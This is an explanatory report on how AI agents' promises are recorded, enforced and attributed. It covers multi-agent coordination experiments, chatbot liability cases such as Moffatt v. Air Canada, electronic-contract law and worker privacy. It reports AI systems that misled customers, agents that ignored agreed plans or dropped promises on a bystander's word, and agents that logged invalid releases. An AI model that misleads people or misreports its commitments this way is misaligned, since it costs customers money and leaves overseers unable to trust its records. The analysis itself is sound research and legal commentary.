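An agent's proposal lists its own steps and the steps it wants its partner to take. If the two sides' plans fit together, software merges them into a commitment. In the notation for social commitments, an agreement in which A supplies planks and B makes the table becomes

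C(A, B, true, planks delivered) and C(B, A, planks delivered, table in the chest).

B has to provide the table only once the planks have arrived. The software checks the agents' inventories and the chest to see whether each agent has done its part, so neither can discharge a commitment just by saying "done".

Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of reaching a commitment, using the same small model, which they had trained for the job:

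| Form of the messages | Tasks completed | Average output (tokens) | Median time to a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCoord's compact notation | 128 of 128 | 79 | 2.3 s |
| The same fields in JSON, a common data format | 128 of 128 | 268 | 7.1 s |
| Conversation | 128 of 128 | 266 | 7.1 s |

The compact notation saved about two thirds of the time. But JSON messages with the same fields took as long as conversation, so the saving came from brevity rather than from making the commitment explicit. These results also can't show that commitments help agents succeed, because every version completed every task, and even the conversational version ended by extracting a structured agreement. With a larger DeepSeek model, GenCoord completed all 768 trials and averaged 4.3 seconds, while conversation completed 766 and averaged 6.2 seconds.

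The length of the commitment did affect success. On kinds of task the models hadn't trained on, agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded in 98.1% of trials, compared with 91.3% for agents that decided one stage at a time. However, the test world didn't change unexpectedly. If the accounts system went down on Wednesday, Ben might regret committing to a week of detailed steps.

The most important result for record-keeping came from giving agents misleading feedback about who should do the crafting. In 480 trials, DeepSeek agents made 403 commitments. They fulfilled all 403 and delivered the product to the right place, but they never completed the original task, because the wrong agent had done the crafting. In other runs, models had to choose an assignment from a written description. Of the 2,198 failures that followed a commitment in those runs, 2,181 occurred because agents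 faithfully carried out the wrong assignment, and 17 were failures of execution.

A ledger would show all of those commitments as kept, even though the work had gone to the wrong agent. Zhu and colleagues could detect the mismatch because they had defined the correct assignment beforehand. In an office, the best available check is usually to show Ana the entry before the work starts and ask her to judge the result at the end.

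### Does the record itself help?

Agents have trouble sticking to agreements that exist only in their messages. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate tasks that clashed in the same piece of code. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both tasks satisfied both in 62% of cases. Two agents unaware of each other did so in 16%, and adding a message channel or a shared file for updates recovered only a small part of the difference. The agents generally discussed the right things, but they read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. *CooperBench* (2026), another test of coding agents, identifies failure to keep promises as one of three causes of poor coordination.

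Making agents declare their plans has had mixed results. In *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) had a planning model state which parts of the code each agent would change, and let two agents work at the same time only if those parts didn't overlap. In the strict version, both features worked in 50% of runs, compared with 23% when agents worked freely. But the strict version made the agents take turns in 97% of runs, and agents that always took turns, without any declarations, also got both features working in 50% of runs.

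A more flexible version, meant to let more agents work in parallel, scored 22%. The software stopped 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to change something it hadn't declared. In 45 of those runs, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong part of it. These declarations were more like reservations than promises, but promises have the same problem, because people discover what a job involves by doing it. A record of commitments therefore needs to be easy to amend.

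*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a system that allows such revisions. When one agent delegates work to another, it opens a record that moves from "requested" to "agreed" and eventually to a verified result or a violation. The agent asked to do the work has no obligation until it agrees. The delegating agent must monitor the work and find a replacement if the other agent fails. If Ben asks Carla for the sales figures, he is therefore still responsible to Ana for the report.

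The researchers divided the tools for each job among several agents so that none could finish alone. Their system, using GPT-5.4, scored 72.8, and the best of ten alternatives scored 66.5. When the researchers removed the record's changing states, the score fell to 56.6, and a separate measure of how well agents reported and recovered from failures fell from 82.8 to 47.8. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that status matters. However, part of the system's lead may come from how it handed out the work, because it gave each job to all the agents at the start. When it gave the job only to the most relevant agent, it scored 61.5, below the best alternative.

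Enforcement can matter as much as the record. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two players cross a board by giving up a coloured chip for each square. On some boards, neither player has all the colours it needs. When deals were non-binding, both players finished in 61% of those games. When software stored their agreement as structured data and carried it out automatically, both finished in 79%. When a judge model instead enforced the agreement by interpreting their original conversation, both finished in only 46%.

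Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal, so the players still needed further deals. Players with a conversational contract proposed about half as many of these as those with the other kind, and when they declined a deal, they nearly always said the contract made it unnecessary. The incomplete agreement seems to have given them false confidence. The six models were fairly old, and each played against a copy of itself, mostly once per board. The experiment did not test a record without enforcement, so it can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of enforcement.

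Labelling messages has produced no clear benefit by itself. In *From Debate to Deliberation*, Prakash (2026) had four agents discuss problems using fourteen labelled moves, such as "propose" and "challenge". They did better than agents in an unstructured debate on non-routine tasks, but a single agent outperformed them overall with about 1/62 of the tokens. *G2CP* reports 73% less text between agents and 34% better accuracy than with free-text messages, but its labelled messages are also precise queries on a shared database, which could account for most of the improvement. Its rules also commit an agent to answering as soon as another agent sends it a request. This is workable when one operator runs all the agents, but between companies it would let one company's agent commit another's just by sending a request.

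Confidentiality can also prevent companies from keeping a single shared record of commitments. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) give the example of an airline whose agent negotiates with three hotels for rooms for stranded passengers. No hotel may see another's terms, so the airline shares a separate record with each hotel, and only the airline can combine the three. Eberhardt and Habiba still think a signed record could help an agent inside the airline that joins late or restarts after a failure. They have designed an experiment to compare such a record with ordinary messages backed by equally good evidence, but have not yet run it.

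## Who answers for an agent's promise

If Ben is an AI agent and breaks his promise, Ana needs a person or company that must answer for what he wrote. Courts have begun to hear such claims, though mostly about chatbots' false statements rather than broken promises.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, he looked for flights to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But according to another page of the website, linked in the reply, the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and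 applied for the reduced rate on 17 November, but never got it. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission", though the airline never explicitly made that claim. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another.

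Moffatt won because Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a promise. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The legal ground affects what a claimant must prove and how much they can recover. If Ben's company contracts to deliver a report by Thursday and doesn't, Ana usually doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Damages for breach of contract aim to put her where she would have been if the company had kept its promise. If the report was to cost $500 and a replacement costs $2,000, she can claim the extra $1,500. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put her where she would have been if nobody had misled her, which may be worth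 much less. Moffatt received roughly what he would have saved if the chatbot had been right, but only because Rivers treated the bereavement fare as the flights' market value.

The chatbot had also described an existing refund policy, whereas "I'll send it by Thursday" is about the future and need not be false when Ben writes it. An empty commitment is closer to Moffatt's case. An agent that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" implies that it can send a reminder, and its operator could have checked whether that was true. A customer who relied on that message and lost money might therefore have a claim like Moffatt's.

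The decision has limited authority because small-claims rulings of this kind don't bind other courts. The legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Sookman (2024) saw it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The customer's conversation with the chatbot took place nearly three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

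### Rulings and incidents since then

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026, in a judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. A chatbot on the website of a company offering beauty treatments had described the two doctors who ran the company as medical specialists. They were not, and the claim appeared nowhere else on the website. The company denied responsibility for the chatbot's answers, but the court held that the answers broke unfair competition law. According to the law firm CMS, the judgment was not yet final in June 2026 and the court had allowed an appeal. DLA Piper (2026) read this case and Moffatt's as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to static web pages.

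The other German case concerned the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. A Munich court treated them as Google's own content (official text, Gesetze Bayern 2026), so Google could not rely on the legal protections for search engines and companies that host other people's material. Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcomed the ruling in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* and noted that the court, much like Rivers, had rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves.

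A Chinese case came closer to a broken promise. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI application about a university, and it invented a campus. When he showed it evidence to the contrary, it said it would compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, the application had offered 100,000 yuan, and Liang claimed 9,999 yuan, arguing that the offer was a binding promise.

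The court refused. It reasoned that an AI lacks the legal status to express binding intentions, and that the developer had not authorised this one to do so on the company's behalf, Sixth Tone reported. Neither side appealed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, so the judgment is final.

The two outcomes can be reconciled because the systems were deployed for different purposes. Air Canada had installed a chatbot to answer questions about its fares, and customers had good reason to think the answers came from the airline. Liang was using a general assistant that its developer had not set up to settle claims. A harder case would be a shop's support bot that promises a refund when the shop has deployed it only to discuss refunds, not to grant them.

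A similar dispute in Toronto in June 2026 did not reach court. A BMW dealership's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer named Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for his car, enough to clear what he still owed on it. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, he asked for C$28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in that afternoon. An employee then called to withdraw the offer. Carscoops reported that the dealership valued the car at closer to C$20,000, and that Quinn had never identified itself as an AI. After the broadcaster CBC contacted the dealership, it reinstated the original offer and Giacomelli got his money, though bad publicity may have had more to do with this than any legal duty.

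None of these cases involved an agent that bought something its owner didn't want. The law on contracts made by software is the best guide to who answers for such a purchase.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

American law dealt with part of the problem long before language models. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew its terms, and a program can also form a contract with a person.

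According to the official comments, the intention needed for such a contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine". They describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that could learn and rewrite their own instructions, citing a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

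The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Unlike the American statute, it expressly covers systems that don't behave predictably, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it. The guide by UNCITRAL (2025) explains how the Model Law's rules are meant to work.

| | Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | UNCITRAL Model Law |
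|---|---|---|
| Does a person have to review the agent's act? | No | No |
| Whose act is it? | The person whose tool the agent is | Whoever the parties' agreed procedure identifies, or else the person who uses the system for that purpose |
| What if the agent's output is unexpected? | Usually a matter for the ordinary law of mistake | It is still that person's act, though an optional rule may stop the other side from relying on it |
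| What if a person makes a slip when dealing with an agent? | The person can sometimes undo it | Left to other law |

The American rule on slips protects people who deal with machines. If Ana is a person and mistakenly orders 1,000 copies from Ben instead of 100, she can cancel the order if Ben gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report the error promptly, return or destroy the copies as instructed, and not have benefited from them. Ben's company can prevent such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen. If Ben turns 100 into 1,000, the rule doesn't apply, and the company has to rely mainly on the law of mistake.

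UNCITRAL starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in business bears the risk of its output. A court would identify that person by asking who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited, without having to establish anyone's state of mind. So if Ben runs on another company's platform, Ana can bring her claim against the company that uses Ben, and that company can pursue its supplier separately. Attribution only identifies the person behind an act, and whether that person has to pay depends on other law.

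Under the optional rule, Ana can't rely on Ben's act if his company could not reasonably have expected it and she knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. If Ben offers her a $500 report for five cents, she probably can't hold the company to it. If he promises Thursday when his company would never have agreed to anything before Friday, the promise stands, because she has no way of knowing that. Quinn's offer is closer to the second case. It was about a third too high, but Giacomelli thought he was dealing with a person, and an offer that cleared his debt was not absurd. His request for more is a bigger problem. A counter-offer ordinarily ends the offer it answers, and "sounds reasonable" may not amount to accepting C$28,000.

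Companies can settle much of this in advance, for example by agreeing that their agents may set dates but not prices. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

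### Can an agent itself promise?

The law avoids this question by treating Ben as a tool. Philosophers can't avoid it so easily, because they disagree about what it takes to make a promise. Three plausible requirements are intention, understanding and liability to sanction, and how well agents meet them varies from one to the next.

On Searle's account, a promiser must intend to take on an obligation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it will do. By that standard, an agent that schedules a report, works around a broken accounts system and delivers on Thursday did intend to deliver. But Ben could intend to deliver without promising anything. An intention to be bound would show in what he does when somebody tells him to stop. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, several models dropped a promise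 when a bystander told them to, as if it were an ordinary task rather than something they owed to a particular person. A written policy helped some of them, but it is hard to distinguish an agent that recognises an obligation from one that follows a rule about cancellations.

Atiyah's test doesn't depend on the agent's intention, only on how Ana can reasonably interpret Ben's behaviour. But she might just as reasonably think his company is bound, especially if he writes from its address about its reports.

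Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese convincingly by following a rulebook. The man doesn't understand his own answers. If Searle is right, Ben doesn't understand "Thursday", let alone "I promise". A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system may understand.

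People who regard understanding as a set of abilities can test for it by checking whether Ben knows what would count as the report, what would excuse a delay, and who could release him from the promise. Children learn such things gradually, and adults take a six-year-old's promises half seriously. Agents have many of these abilities, though unevenly. These tests won't persuade anyone who accepts Searle's argument, because Searle grants from the start that the answers are perfect.

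Agents fall shortest on liability to sanction. Ana can demand an explanation from Ben and will get a fluent one, but he loses nothing by giving it. His operator can retrain him or switch him off, but it is doubtful whether that punishes him, particularly if the copy that runs on Friday has no memory of Monday. People with no money make promises all the time, and they can still lose a friend's trust and mind losing it, so Ben's lack of money can't be the obstacle.

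The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. An agent with its own money would have something to lose, and Ana could sue it. It would legally be a debtor, but that wouldn't show that it understood its debts. Companies can already owe money, although nobody thinks a company has a mind apart from the people who run it.

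For now, it seems best to say the company promises through Ben if it has put him in a position to make such arrangements. If it hasn't, he may have misled Ana on its behalf, and she may have a claim if the company was careless. Someone who thinks Ben also promises in his own right can accept this, provided his promise doesn't replace the company's. Otherwise the company could tell Ana to collect from Ben, who has no assets, which is roughly what Rivers thought Air Canada was trying to do.

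### What a log proves and what a commitment record proves

Once Ana knows whom to pursue, she needs evidence. An activity log records events such as messages and tool calls. A commitment record shows what somebody owed, to whom, and who released them. Suppose Ben's company promises Ana the report by Thursday. On Wednesday her colleague Dev writes that nobody needs it any more, and Ben stops work. Ana had not asked Dev to do this. She pays consultants $2,000 for a replacement and bills Ben's company.

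| Point in dispute | Activity log | Commitment record |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ben agree to Thursday? | He sent "I'll send it by Thursday" on Monday at 14:05. | Ben's company owes Ana the report by Thursday. |
| Why did he stop? | Dev's message arrived on Wednesday at 10:12, and Ben cancelled the job a minute later. | The status changed to "released", on Dev's word. |
| Could Dev release him? | Nothing in the log settles this. | Only Ana could, and she had named no deputy. |
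| Did Ana get a report? | Ben's system sent no file. | Nobody has entered a delivery. |

A judge needs both the log, which supports the company's account of why Ben stopped, and the commitment record, which supports Ana's claim that he should not have. A commitment record contains somebody's conclusions, which may be wrong. The models that Wei and colleagues tested, for example, entered releases that were not valid. Each entry should therefore point to the message it is based on, so that a judge can read Dev's words and see whether they even looked like a release. If Ana had cancelled the report by telephone, the cancellation might be missing from both records.

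The outcome of Moffatt's case depended partly on records, and his were better than Air Canada's. He had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on its contractual terms without producing them, and offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted the figure of about C$380 a flight that Moffatt said he had heard by telephone.

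Ana would be unwise to rely on getting the log from Ben's company. UNCITRAL's Model Law doesn't require companies to disclose operation logs, though UNCITRAL notes that other laws may, and the logs may belong to a supplier who is entitled to keep them secret. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives companies a reason to let customers keep copies, because a sender who prevents the recipient from storing a record can't enforce it against that recipient. Under the Act, an automatic acknowledgement proves that a message arrived, but not that the content received matches what was sent.

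If Ben's company holds the only copy of the record, it could later change "Thursday" to "Friday". One safeguard is to include in each entry a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry makes the hashes stop matching. But the company could recompute them all, and nobody would notice unless an outsider had kept one of the original hashes. It is simpler to send Ana a signed copy of each entry when Ben makes it, and to require her signature for a release, much as signed payment mandates record a buyer's permission. Dev's message would then have had no effect until Ana confirmed it.

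American law has a stricter model for promissory notes, which are written promises to pay. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a system can establish who controls an electronic note by keeping a single authoritative copy. Nobody may transfer the note without the holder's consent, and any revision must be recognisable as authorised or unauthorised. These rules would be excessive for a promise to send a weekly report, but the last one would be worth copying in any commitment record that two companies share.

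### When the record includes employees' promises

Suppose Carla, a person who works for Ben's company, writes to Ben, "I'll get you the sales figures by Wednesday." A ledger that records Ben's promises will probably record hers too. Unlike Ben, Carla has a career that the record could damage, so Suchman's worry about managers using records to call people to account applies directly to her.

In the European Union, a list of Carla's promises is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. Her employer needs a lawful reason to keep it, has to tell her what it is for, and may not keep it longer than that purpose requires. Her consent will rarely be enough, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. She can ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected, which matters if software has inferred a promise from a remark she meant as a guess. If the company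 introduced the list to coordinate reports, it can't simply start using it to rank staff.

The European Court of Human Rights has also limited how far employers may read workers' messages. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had dismissed an engineer after monitoring his messaging account. The court ruled that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his private life. It said they should have asked, among other things, whether he had known in advance how extensive the monitoring would be and whether the company could have used a less intrusive method. A ledger that scans every message for promises would be harder to justify under this test than one that records only what Carla has confirmed.

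The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. Its rules for these systems take effect in stages and require employers, among other things, to tell workers beforehand. A ledger that gave Carla a reliability score would probably count as high-risk, but one that only reminded her about Wednesday probably wouldn't. A less demanding New York State law requires private employers that monitor email or internet use to give new employees written notice and get them to acknowledge it, but doesn't restrict what the employer then does with a list of promises.

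Carla has a right to have her entry corrected, and the company can do this even in a record that nobody can alter, by adding a correction and leaving the old entry visible as superseded, as bookkeepers do. Deletion is harder, but the company could store the text of her promise separately and keep only the hash in the chain, so that deleting the text doesn't break the record. A regulator may regard even the hash as personal data. The company may also be allowed to keep an entry that it needs for a legal claim.

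If everything is in one ledger, Ana's dispute could expose Carla's promise to another company's lawyers. Ben's company can largely avoid this by keeping two ledgers. The one it shares with Ana needs to show only that the company owes her a report. Carla's promise can stay in the other, which only she and the people who need the figures can read.
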